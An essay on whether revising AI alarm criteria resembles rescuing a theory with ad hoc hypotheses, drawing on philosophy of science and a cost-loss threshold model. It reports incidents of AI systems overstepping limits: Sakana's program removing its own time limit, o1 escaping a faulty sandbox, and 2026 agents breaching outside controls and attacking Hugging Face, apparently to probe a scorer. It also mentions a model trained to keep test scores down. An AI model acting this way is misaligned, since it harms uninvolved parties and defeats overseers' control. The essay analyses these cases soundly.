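# Ad hoc hypotheses and revised alarm criteria for AI: whether changing a rule for action is like rescuing a theory

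## What an alarm criterion is and how it gets revised

An alarm criterion is a rule, stated in advance, that names an observation and the action or change of attitude that should follow if it occurs. Commentators on artificial intelligence (AI), companies that build it and, more recently, legislators have set rules saying that if a system ever does a certain thing, people should worry, add safeguards or stop. Some of them changed the rule after a system did that thing or came close. Critics compare this to defending a theory with what philosophers of science call an ad hoc hypothesis, an assumption whose only merit is that it saves the theory from contrary evidence.

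Scott Alexander described the pattern in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a 2024 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its creators had never programmed and did not want, and try to edit its own code to gain power or hack its way out of its test environment. By 2024 AI systems had done all of this, and each time people had found a reason not to mind. Language models state falsehoods, but people call these hallucinations and attribute them to the way the models learn. Microsoft's Bing chatbot professed its love to a newspaper reporter and tried to break up his marriage, but this looked more like buggy code than revolt.

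Alexander discussed two recent cases. Sakana, a Japanese startup, had built an "AI scientist", a program that proposes computer experiments, runs them and writes up the results. The researchers gave it a time limit, and when it could not finish a paper in time, it edited its own code to remove the limit. Jimmy Koppel, the only person Alexander could find who had examined the case in depth, was unimpressed. The program's coding tool shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. The error here was a timeout, so the model removed the time limit. The other case involved o1, an OpenAI model also called Strawberry. Testers asked it to hack into a protected file inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they had set up the sandbox incorrectly and the file was unreachable. The model got into a misconfigured part of the surrounding system and used it to start a new sandbox containing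 the file. OpenAI judged the behaviour benign but said it showed elements of power seeking. Alexander's interpretation was that the testers had told a hacking AI to hack and had forgotten to put their own systems off limits.

He did not accuse anyone of bad faith, and he granted that nobody should live in fear just because GPT-4 makes up journal references. But he worried about a future, which he could not quite rule out, in which everyone knows that AI systems try to escape and to deceive, and everyone treats this as a cybersecurity problem, because "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it".

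### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models on a hard hacking benchmark, the agents (copies of a model that carry out long computer tasks on their own) bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the training of a model by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*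 (2026).

Its rival Anthropic also had incidents, in which models under test gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in outside hacking tests of unreleased models and a halt of several weeks to the riskier parts of reinforcement learning. At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask for a pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, reproduces their reasoning that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

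Alexander's vision, then, has failed as a forecast about everybody. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the intrusion the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The legislators who led the writing of three state laws on AI safety called the models' behaviour alarming in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). In late September OpenAI halted training of its latest models for the second time in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). That halt lasted 11 days, according to *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, from the Israeli news site ynet. The halts are better evidence of alarm than the statements, because OpenAI gave something up by stopping.

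It also matters that a less alarming explanation was readily available. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, with reduced safeguards. The benchmark had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that the agents discussed on their message board during the incident were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround its public product. Anyone who had dismissed the o1 incident could have dismissed this one on much the same grounds. OpenAI gave all these explanations and still called the episode a "warning shot".

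As early as late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The company conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. This may be the habituation that Alexander feared, though OpenAI's account suggests a more ordinary failure, because the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or grasp what it meant. Some people were not alarmed at all. Condon reported that President Trump thought fears of AI were overblown and ruled out "putting on brakes".

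### Four parts

The phrase "hack its way out of its testing environment" describes both what o1 did in 2024 and what OpenAI's agents did in 2026, but the first event was treated as a curiosity and the second led to a halt in training runs. To explain the different reactions, it helps to separate the parts of an alarm criterion, which is easiest with an example that doesn't involve computers.

Suppose the council of a riverside town resolves that everyone must leave the low streets if the water reaches four metres at the bridge. The trigger is the observable event, a reading of four metres. The response is the action the rule requires, which is leaving. The rule also depends on an evidential link and an action threshold, which the council leaves unstated. The evidential link is the factual claim that the trigger makes danger likely to some degree. For example, the low streets might flood one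 time in five when the river is at four metres. The action threshold is the probability of danger above which acting is better than not acting, given the options and how bad the consequences would be. If leaving is a nuisance and drowning a catastrophe, the council might set this threshold at one in ten. Four metres is a sensible trigger only because one in five is more than one in ten.

The old worry about escape has the same parts. The trigger is a system breaking out of its test environment, and the response is alarm, whatever that amounts to in practice. The link is the claim that a system which does this probably has dangerous dispositions, or soon will. Hardly anyone who voiced the worry gave an action threshold. Read literally, the trigger was met by o1, but people then denied the link because a faulty sandbox and an instruction to hack explained the escape well enough. The July 2026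 escape also involved days of persistence, hundreds of agents working together, and damage to a company that had no part in the test. These facts all bear on how likely danger is, but none of them is in the trigger's wording.

Suppose the council moves its line from four metres to five. An engineer may have shown that at four metres the low streets flood only one time in fifty. Or the engineer may have found nothing, and the road out of town may have become so dangerous that leaving is worthwhile only when a flood is more likely than not. Because the new resolution leaves out the middle parts, it reads the same in both cases, and a resident cannot tell whether the council has been honest with her by comparing the old text with the new.

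### Who lays down the rule

A commentator who says "I would worry if an AI did that" promises little more than a change of attitude. Such statements tend to be vague about the trigger, even when experts make them together. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how AI developers might agree to stop, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Nearly everyone can agree with that because "sufficiently" leaves the trigger open. Two experts who agreed could look at the same test result and disagree about whether to pause, without either contradicting their survey answer.

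Companies have written their if-then commitments into safety frameworks, documents that set out which capabilities call for which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Nine use capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that serve as triggers. G42's threshold for biology is the ability to enable someone with only introductory experience of the subject to develop a biological weapon. The usual response is to tighten security around the model and limit its release. Eight of the twelve also name conditions for halting development. Meta committed to stop if a model reached its critical level of risk, unless it could mitigate the risk.

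A capability threshold is a trigger for action, whereas an action threshold is a probability. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, shows how different the two are. A developer could write its rule directly in terms of risk, as aviation regulators do when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Such a rule makes the estimate of danger explicit, but nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably, because past data are lacking and the ways these systems fail are not well understood. At the other extreme, a developer could use the amount of computation that goes into training. This is easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger, since better methods now produce capable models with less computation. Most companies settled on capabilities as a compromise. The Forum calls them "an indirect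 proxy for risk", so the value of a capability threshold depends on the evidence linking the capability to the risk.

A legal trigger binds people who did not choose to make the rule. Legislators can specify the triggering observation themselves, such as an amount of computing power, but the two texts that METR quotes leave much of the choice to the developer. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI undertake to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. When a model reaches the top tier, its developer therefore has to define a higher one, but nothing in this requirement cancels what the developer owed at the tier below.

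These differences affect how easily a rule can change, and who notices. A commentator can revise a worry quickly and privately, while a company revises a published document. All twelve frameworks describe how the company will update them, but not all of them name a condition for halting development. A criterion's revision policy is the practice, written or unwritten, that determines when and why the criterion may change.

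### What changes when a criterion changes

People can disagree in good faith about whether an alarm criterion has been met, before anyone revises it. Alexander's list of danger signs included an AI editing its own code *to gain more power*. If Koppel is right, Sakana's program edited its code to clear an error message, so someone who is not alarmed by it is applying the original criterion unchanged.

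Redescribing the trigger goes further. The speaker now says that an escape counts only if nobody had asked the system to hack, or only if it reaches the outside world. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 essay on tests of AI progress, gives two respectable reasons for this kind of change. One is that people often pick a tidy proxy for what they care about, and the proxy turns out to be easier than the real thing. GPT-4, for example, could pass the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliability that practising law requires. The other is that a system can meet the letter of a test in a way that defeats its purpose. A milestone of "the first published book by an AI" would have been met in 1984 by a program called Racter, whose collection of near-nonsense found a publisher because a computer had written it. What a trigger measures can also change while its wording stays the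 same. One measure of progress discussed in the essay is the share of open requests on software projects that an AI could handle. That share would always stay near zero, because people would already have used AI to clear the requests it could do.

People can also leave the trigger unchanged and accept that it occurred, but deny that it means what they had thought it would. When Alexander studied philosophy, around 2004, a popular view was that a computer that said it was conscious, without being programmed to say so, probably was. Language models without their commercial filters later began to say they were conscious, and people dismissed this as imitation of the human writing the models were trained on. There was some reason to doubt that such a statement indicated consciousness, because few people in 2004 had imagined a machine that would learn to talk from what people write about themselves.

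Raising the action threshold is harder to detect because so few people state one. Someone may accept that an incident happened and that it points to danger, and still hold that the danger must be greater before a halt is justified. Trump's reply in September combined two objections. The first, that the fears are overblown, disputes the link between incidents and danger. The second, that critics want to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", concerns what the US would lose by slowing down, and it would have the same force if the fears were sound. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also considered the drawbacks of slowing down, but they concluded that if slowing down alone would give up too much, one can look for a way to slow down together, and so lower the threshold again.

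A softened response keeps the rule's condition but weakens the action it requires. At four metres, the town hands out sandbags instead of ordering people to leave, and a company that had promised to stop now promises closer monitoring instead. Last, people can drop the rule altogether. This happened to the Turing test, which counts a machine as thinking if it can pass for human in conversation. Alexander observed in 2024 that nobody had put the latest models through a full version of the test and that it didn't matter whether anyone did.

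People also revise alarm criteria to make them stricter. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model might meet the most severe level of hacking ability in its framework, and said in the same post that it would revise the framework. The changes the post describes add requirements, although the timing may raise suspicion. They call for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and monitoring of more kinds of work. A theory of what is wrong with revising an alarm criterion must account for rules that people tighten under pressure from events as well as rules that they relax.

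An alarm criterion is a rule about when to act, whereas a theory is an account of how things are. The rule combines a factual claim with a judgement about when acting is worth the drawbacks, and people can rightly revise that judgement as the drawbacks, their options and their information change. Revising a criterion can still look like rescuing a theory with an ad hoc hypothesis, because in many cases of both, someone said in advance what would count, it happened, and afterwards it did not count. Does the charge of ad hocness apply to the whole rule, part of it, or none of it? Where it does not apply, what must a person still do to be consistent if they said "if this happens, I will act" and then did not act when it happened?

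## What makes a hypothesis ad hoc, and whether a rule can be

Whether a rule can be ad hoc depends on what the term means. In Latin it means "to this", and in everyday English it is often harmless, as in an ad hoc committee, which meets for a single purpose. Philosophers of science use it as a criticism. Since the 1930s they have disagreed about what is wrong with adding an assumption to save a theory, and most have tested their answers on the same case from physics.

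### The contraction hypothesis

In the 1880s physicists believed that light travels through a medium, the ether, much as sound travels through air. The Earth would then be moving through the ether, and Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the motion. Their instrument split a beam of light, sent the two halves out at right angles and brought both back to a single screen. The half that travelled along the line of the Earth's motion should have taken longer, but the two always arrived at virtually the same time. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that objects shrink in their direction of travel, which would shorten the slower half's path. This contraction hypothesis rescued the ether theory, but hardly anyone liked it. Michelson found it rather artificial. Einstein called it ad hoc, and Lorentz wrote to Einstein in 1915 that he had thought so too.

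Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, objected to such hypotheses because they shield a theory from tests. He counted a theory as scientific only if it was falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. He saw that a determined defender can always avoid refutation by adding a hypothesis, changing the meaning of a term, dismissing the experimenter as unreliable or a liar, or insisting that someone will one day derive the awkward result from the theory. Logic rules out none of this, so he proposed rules of conduct for scientists. Under these rules, a scientist may add a hypothesis only if it makes the theory more falsifiable, which means that the enlarged theory excludes more possible observations. Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, by which no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state, met this standard. The contraction hypothesis did not,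 he wrote, because it had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored agreement between theory and experiment.

Popper had picked the wrong example. Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that the ether theory still made a testable prediction after Lorentz and FitzGerald had added the contraction hypothesis. The contraction hid the effect of turning the instrument, but a change in the instrument's speed should still have had a detectable effect. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for that effect and did not find it. Popper admitted the mistake in a footnote, but added that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity, so it could illustrate degrees of ad hocness. This difference in testability doesn't explain why physicists disliked the hypothesis. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, quotes the historian Gerald Holton, who found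 that no one at the time was really interested in its further predictions. If so, physicists can hardly have disliked it for lacking such predictions.

In Schindler's summary, Imre Lakatos, who set out to improve on Popper's philosophy, distinguished three senses of "ad hoc". A hypothesis is ad hoc in the first sense if it makes no new predictions, in the second if it makes new predictions but none have been confirmed, and in the third if it is not an integral part of a research programme's "positive heuristic", the programme's plan for developing its theories. The contraction hypothesis made a new prediction that turned out to be false, so it was ad hoc in the second sense. It is harder to say whether it was ad hoc in the third, because Lorentz went on looking for a reason why someone who believed in the ether should expect objects to shrink.

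Many later philosophers have adopted a version of the demand for confirmation, on which a hypothesis is ad hoc if nothing supports it except the evidence that prompted it. Schindler gives counterexamples in both directions. When Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, those irregularities were their only evidence, yet there is no sign that astronomers thought the proposal ad hoc, even before anyone had seen Neptune. Conversely, physicists had complained that the Higgs mechanism, part of the standard theory of particles, contained many quantities whose values they had to take from experiments. The discovery of the Higgs boson gave the mechanism independent support but did not resolve that complaint.

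On his own account, a hypothesis introduced to save a theory from refutation by some data is ad hoc if and only if the data are evidence for it and it appears arbitrary, because neither the theory nor the accepted background theories give a good reason to believe it rather than its denial. The reason may be a deduction or an explanation, and the theory that supplies it must itself have empirical support, since otherwise one could excuse any hypothesis by inventing a theory to go with it. Newtonian mechanics gave astronomers a good reason to expect another planet. Lorentz, by contrast, could derive the contraction only by assuming that the forces holding solid bodies together change with motion in the way electrical forces do, and he admitted that there was "no reason" to assume this. He later told Einstein that the hypothesis would have looked less ad hoc if he had put more stress on the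 analogy between the two kinds of force, so he evidently thought that it lacked a reason from theory.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a single fault to define. Hunt (2012), in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, concludes that scientists apply the term according to their individual aesthetic senses, and that it loses all meaning if later data can make a hypothesis cease to be ad hoc. Greg Bamford, as reported by Boudry (2013) in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, objects that Popper slid between the ordinary sense of the term and a technical one, and that science has sometimes progressed through added hypotheses that gave a theory no new empirical content. Schindler answers Hunt that scientists who disagree about a case may simply be mistaken, and that if ad hoc hypotheses were as good as any others, people could patch up every theory and would have no rational way to choose between them. This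 reply gives good reason to think that there is a fault but weaker reason to think that there is only one, and the failure of successive definitions on the contraction hypothesis favours Bamford on that point.

Boudry's own view is that the fault lies in how people use a hypothesis over time. He takes his examples from pseudoscience, where few doubt that something is wrong. Some parapsychologists have explained failed experiments by saying that sceptical observers give off a negative influence that cancels psychic powers. An astrologer whose prediction from a client's birth date has failed may say that the stars at the moment of conception matter too. Nothing limits when people may use such excuses, so the excuses can accommodate any observation. People also use them selectively, as when the astrologer ignores conception as long as the birth date gives the right answers. On this view, one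 often cannot tell whether a hypothesis is ad hoc by examining it alone, and has to know when its defenders bring it up and when they leave it out.

### The case for exempting rules

All these philosophers describe a similar episode, in which an observation counts against a theory and someone adds an assumption that removes the conflict. An observation can conflict with a theory only if the theory is true or false and has empirical content, meaning that it excludes some observations. And an assumption can be criticized for having too little support only if evidence, or a theory backed by evidence, could have supported it.

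A defender of revised alarm criteria can turn this into an argument.

1. To call a change ad hoc is to say that someone made it to save a claim from contrary evidence, without adequate reason to think the change correct.
2. Such a charge makes sense only if its target is true or false, has empirical content and can draw support from evidence.
3. An alarm criterion is a rule for action, and a rule is neither true nor false, excludes no observation and draws no support from evidence.
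4. Therefore no change to an alarm criterion is ad hoc.

The riverside council's resolution that people must leave the low streets at four metres illustrates the third premise. A reading of four metres does not contradict the resolution, because the council made it for that event. If the residents then stay at home, they break the rule but do not show it to be false, as they would with a forecast that the low streets would be empty by evening. Old flood records may persuade the council that the rule is unwise, but that would not make it false.

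The defender can add that people change rules for reasons that would be disreputable in science. If the road out of town becomes dangerous, the council has a good reason to wait for a higher river level before making people leave, but no reason to believe that the river is lower. Similarly, a physicist who had spent his career on the ether had a lot to lose, but that was no evidence that objects shrink.

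Action also has deadlines. Popper described science as a game without end, which anyone who declares a theory finally verified has quit. Copernicus's followers could wait for evidence. His system implied that the stars should appear to shift as the Earth goes round the Sun, and astronomers did not observe the shift until the nineteenth century. A council that waits for certainty about a flood before ordering an evacuation has in effect decided that people will stay. It also cannot always match its action to its degree of confidence. Someone who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break can offer betting odds that match her belief exactly, but as Jeffrey (1956) remarked in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, a skater cannot fall only part of the way in.

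A rule also changes what people do, whereas a theory about the planets doesn't change how they move. Residents who must leave when the river reaches four metres may start packing at three and a half. A company that must stop development when its model reaches a certain test score has a motive to test less often, or to train the model to keep its score down. The rule may then need changing because people have adapted to it, even if the river and the danger have not changed.

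Together, these differences show that someone who revises a criterion need not have the motives or reasons of someone rescuing a theory. They do not establish the third premise, though, which is open to several objections.

### Popper's rules for scientists

Popper supports this argument only in part. He agreed that nobody can refute a rule. He wrote that the rules of scientific method are conventions, comparable to the rules of chess, and that his only reason for proposing the standard of falsifiability was that it is fruitful. One of his examples is the rule that scientists may not drop a hypothesis that has stood up to tests unless they have a good reason, such as the arrival of a rival that they can test more severely. But he did not think that all conventions were equally good. His supreme rule was that scientists must design the other rules so that none of them protects any statement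 in science against falsification.

A rule can do the same damage as an ad hoc hypothesis. A company might count a model as dangerous if it escapes from its test environment, but narrow the definition of an escape each time one occurs. Even if the company's document contains no theory, these revisions protect a factual claim, that its models are not dangerous, from any evidence the models' behavior could provide. A critic can rightly call the revisions ad hoc for that reason, but not because the escapes refuted the rule.

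Popper's rules about definitions apply even more directly to revising triggers. He let scientists change a term's definition when this was useful, as long as they treated the result as a new system and examined it afresh. He forbade "surreptitious alterations of usage" for terms defined only by usage. A commentator makes such an alteration if she quietly starts using "escape" only for break-outs that reach the internet. She could instead announce the narrower meaning and work out which past incidents would have met it, so that others could judge whether the new trigger still served the purpose of the old one.

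A convention may be neither true nor false, but people adopt it for a purpose, and whether it serves that purpose is a question of fact. Maxwell (1972), in *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method*, objects that Popper never gave any reason to think that his rules offer a better hope of achieving the aims of science than other rules. The objection depends on the assumption that anyone who recommends a rule should support it with a claim that could turn out false. Similarly, the town council can say that its resolution is only an instruction, but it chose four metres because of a belief about when the low streets flood, and that belief could be false.

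Conventions are also agreements between people. *Science: the rules of the game* (2010) uses game theory to examine Popper's proposal, and treats the norms of method as terms of a contract among researchers about which moves in an argument are legitimate. If this model is right, a researcher who changes a norm to suit her own case has wronged her colleagues, and they can say so without claiming that the norm was true.

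### Do costs bear on theories too?

The contrast between rules and theories relies on the claim that the consequences of a mistake are no reason to believe anything. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot ignore those consequences, because their work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

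If this is right, accepting a theory looks much like adopting an alarm criterion. In both cases a person compares the strength of the evidence with a standard that depends on what is at stake, so a defender of revised criteria can no longer say that only rules depend on the stakes.

Jeffrey drew the opposite conclusion from similar examples, arguing that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of roller-skate ball bearings that sample tests had shown were equally likely to be sound. One might reasonably use the bearings and withhold the vaccine. But the vaccine could be meant for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis that it contains no active virus doesn't specify which. The same hypothesis bears on many decisions with different consequences, and a law of nature bears on an enormous variety of them, so it makes no sense to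 speak of the harm of accepting it wrongly. Scientists should therefore assign probabilities to hypotheses, which anyone making a decision can combine with the consequences of that decision.

Rudner had already considered the suggestion that scientists need only state probabilities. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 80 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 80 per cent, and has had to judge that her evidence was good enough to accept it. Jeffrey could reply that being 80 per cent confident is a state of mind and requires no further act of acceptance. This reply is less convincing for a committee that must agree on a figure and publish it.

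Levi (1960), in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?*, held that scientists do accept hypotheses but denied that practical consequences govern acceptance. He argued that accepting a hypothesis as true differs from acting on it for a particular purpose. In his view, a scientist who commits herself to scientific standards of inference also commits herself to standards of caution, which do not vary with how other people will use her results. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but she defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She argues that, for practical reasons, these scientists cannot communicate their results without making value judgements.

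Even if Rudner wins this debate, the contrast survives in a narrower form. The seriousness of a possible mistake affects how much evidence a person should demand, but not how strong the evidence is. The thought of poisoned patients doesn't make a drug more likely to be toxic. The debate also shows that what people say after an incident can be ambiguous. When OpenAI's model o1 got round a faulty sandbox during a hacking test in 2024, someone might have said "I don't accept that this shows danger". She might have meant that the escape was weak evidence, or that it was fair evidence but a false alarm would do too much harm. On Rudner's account she can leave this open, but on Jeffrey's she has to state the probability of danger separately from the harm a mistake would do, and a critic can then check the probability against the record.

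### Ad hoc solutions outside science

Most accounts of ad hocness concern hypotheses that conflict with experimental results. In *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, Smid (2023) defines the term for solutions to problems in general, so that it also applies in philosophy and mathematics, where the problem is more often a paradox. On his definition, a solution is ad hoc if and only if it is non-explanatory and it is reasonable to demand an explanatory one. A solution is non-explanatory if it does not diagnose the problem (explain how it arose) or if no good explanation supports the solution.

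His main illustration is the theory that all bread nourishes. At least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. One can repair the theory by saying that all bread nourishes except the bread eaten there at that time. The exception is true, and every acceptable theory must allow for it, but the repair is a clear case of ad hocness because it doesn't explain why that bread was different. Another repair is to say that the bread contained ergot, which is a poison, and that poisoned bread does not nourish. This makes an exception for the same loaves and explains it. By this standard the contraction hypothesis was half successful. It accounted for the puzzling result by supposing that the instrument had shrunk, but Lorentz had no satisfactory explanation of why anything should shrink.

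People who thought escapes were alarming but were not alarmed by o1 had a similar problem. They could say that an escape is alarming except for that one, which is like excluding the village. Or they could say that an escape is alarming unless the testers asked the system to hack and left their own machinery open to it. The second rule includes a diagnosis, so other people can ask whether it is correct and whether it explains enough.

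Smid's analysis of ad hocness applies to fields of inquiry in so far as they aim to explain, and he does not claim to have defined the term for rules. A council that orders people out of their houses is not trying to explain anything. Whether a rule can be ad hoc depends on his condition that one can reasonably demand an explanation. He discusses a dispute about the standard axioms of set theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with collections. Critics call the axioms ad hoc because they block certain paradoxes without explaining them. Penelope Maddy defends them as simple, powerful and, as far as anyone knows, consistent. Smid takes her defence to mean that the demand for an explanation is unreasonable.

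One can defend a rule in the same way, by pointing out that it works. But a person who changes her alarm criterion because it gave a false alarm has said that it did *not* work, so it is reasonable to ask her what went wrong. If she has no answer, her revision is ad hoc in Smid's sense or something very close to it. A person who changes the criterion because leaving has become more dangerous has no failure to explain, though she does need evidence about the road. The definition therefore covers some revisions of a rule and not others, depending on the reason given.

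Lawyers have their own objections to rules made to fit one case. The United States Constitution forbids bills of attainder, by which a legislature punishes particular people without a trial, and ex post facto laws, which make an act criminal after someone has committed it. People object to such laws because the legislators knew whom the law would hurt when they wrote it, or because the people it hurt could not have known of it when they acted. Neither objection is about truth or evidence. If the council redrew its evacuation line to spare the mayor's street, the neighbours would have a complaint of this sort, and the council could not answer it by saying that rules are neither true nor false.

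Requiring general wording does not rule out ad hoc exceptions. Smid gives the example of a principle that every description picks out a set, except where supposing so leads to a contradiction. The exception names no particular case but is still blatantly ad hoc. A similar alarm criterion would be that every escape calls for a halt, except those after which halting would be inconvenient. A better test is whether people stand by an exception when it next applies. The excuse that the testers had asked for hacking applied to o1, and it also applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, since OpenAI had set them a hacking task too. Anyone who accepted it the first time has to accept it again or point to a further difference, such as the harm to a company that had no part in the test. Someone who accepts the excuse when her own company's model escapes, but not when a rival's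 does, is using it selectively, as Boudry's astrologer uses the moment of conception.

### What survives of the argument

The argument holds for two parts of an alarm criterion, the action threshold and the response. If the council judges that a one-in-ten chance of a flood justifies a night away from home, no reading at the bridge can contradict that judgment. If the council later raises the threshold because the road has become dangerous, it is not rescuing a theory, and the only question is whether the added danger justifies the higher threshold.

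The third premise is false for the evidential link. The claim that the low streets flood one time in five when the river stands at four metres is true or false. A long enough record of floods could count against it, and each new flood strengthens or weakens its support. The council's resolution does not state this claim, but without some claim like it the council would have had no reason to choose four metres. A criterion as a whole is a rule, so it cannot be an ad hoc hypothesis, but someone can still defend a change to it with an assumption about danger that is ad hoc by any of the accounts above. Anyone who defends a changed rule by saying that rules cannot be ad hoc must therefore also say why she changed it. If her reason is that the escape was less dangerous than it looked, she has made a factual claim, and that claim can be ad hoc.

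## How costs, options and information set a threshold

If the road out of town becomes dangerous, the riverside council has good reason to raise its action threshold. A short calculation shows how far to raise it and which other changes in circumstances justify a new threshold.

### The formula

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to halt work on a model that is dangerous with probability p. A halt costs C whether or not the danger is real, including delay, lost revenue and the good the model would have done in the meantime. If the danger is real and the company does nothing, the loss is L. A halt averts only a fraction e of that loss, because it may come too late or leave part of the problem unsolved.

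If the company carries on, its expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is pL. If it halts, it pays C and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. Halting is at least as good as carrying on when C + p(1 − e)L is no more than pL, which simplifies to

p ≥ C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio matters. With C = 10, L = 1000 and e = 0.5, a halt costs 10 and averts a loss of 500 if the danger is real, so the company should halt once the probability of danger reaches 2%.

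Suppose the company now learns that its rivals will carry on whatever it does, and that halting alone would avert only a tenth of the loss. This lowers e to 0.1 and raises the threshold to 10%. If the company puts the probability of the danger at 5%, it should have halted before but should now carry on, even though its view of how likely and how bad the danger is has not changed.

New options can also lower the threshold. If engineers find a safeguard that costs 2 instead of 10 and still averts half the loss, the threshold for using it is 0.4%. A company that thought the danger 1% likely, and rightly declined to halt, should adopt the safeguard. Doing so weakens the case for a halt, because the possible loss falls to 500. If a halt would avert half of that, it averts 250 at a cost of 10, so the threshold for halting doubles to 4%. A company can therefore reasonably say that better safeguards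 justify being slower to halt, but only if it uses them.

The threshold also depends on whose losses go into L. If a tenth of the loss would fall on the company and it ignores the rest, its L is 100. With C and e at their original values, its threshold for halting is then 20%, ten times the public's, even if the company and the public agree on every fact.

### Frost, ice and rain

Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version of this formula, the cost-loss model. Someone can pay C to protect against bad weather or risk losing L. Protection prevents the whole loss, so e is 1, and the rule is to act when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to work by Ångström in 1922, while *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather-forecasting system, credits Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*,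 from NOAA, the American government's weather and ocean agency, starts from a fuller version in which people who protect themselves still suffer a "mitigated loss", which corresponds to an e below 1.

Richardson argued that each user can turn a probability forecast into a yes-or-no decision by setting their own threshold, although many people thought such forecasts were useless for that purpose. The threshold is C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. He cites estimates of between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchardists and of 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If the forecast gives a 10% chance of the weather each of them fears, the orchardist should protect the crop and the road authority should not grit, even if they agree about the weather. Similarly, two commentators who agree about the evidence from an AI incident can differ over whether to act.

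A single trigger for everybody serves some people badly. Richardson examined a yes-or-no forecast of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall five days ahead. Users whose C/L was about 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but those whose C/L was below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. An alarm criterion that one person publishes for everyone to follow has the same drawback.

The analogy with AI is weaker in one respect, because Richardson's rule minimises a user's average expense over many occasions. An orchardist faces frost every year, but nobody can average over many AI catastrophes. For a single decision, the rule depends on the more general principle that one should weigh outcomes by their probability and by how bad they are, which may not be proportional to the money lost. Someone who thinks that losing everything is far more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth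 should raise L accordingly, which lowers the threshold. Richardson similarly replaces money with "utility" to cover users who care about more than their average expense.

### When to wait for a test

The formula compares acting now with not acting at all. A company can also find out more before deciding, which can be the right choice even when the probability of danger is above the threshold.

Suppose C, L and e have their original values, so the threshold is 2%, and the probability of danger is 3%. Halting now averts a loss of 500 with probability 0.03 and costs 10 for certain, so it is worth 0.03 × 500 − 10 = 5. The company can instead wait for a perfect test, but the delay reduces the loss it can avert from 500 to 400. It will then halt only if the test finds danger, so waiting is worth 0.03 × (400 − 10) = 11.7. Waiting is worth more because the company has a 97% chance of avoiding the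 cost of halting.

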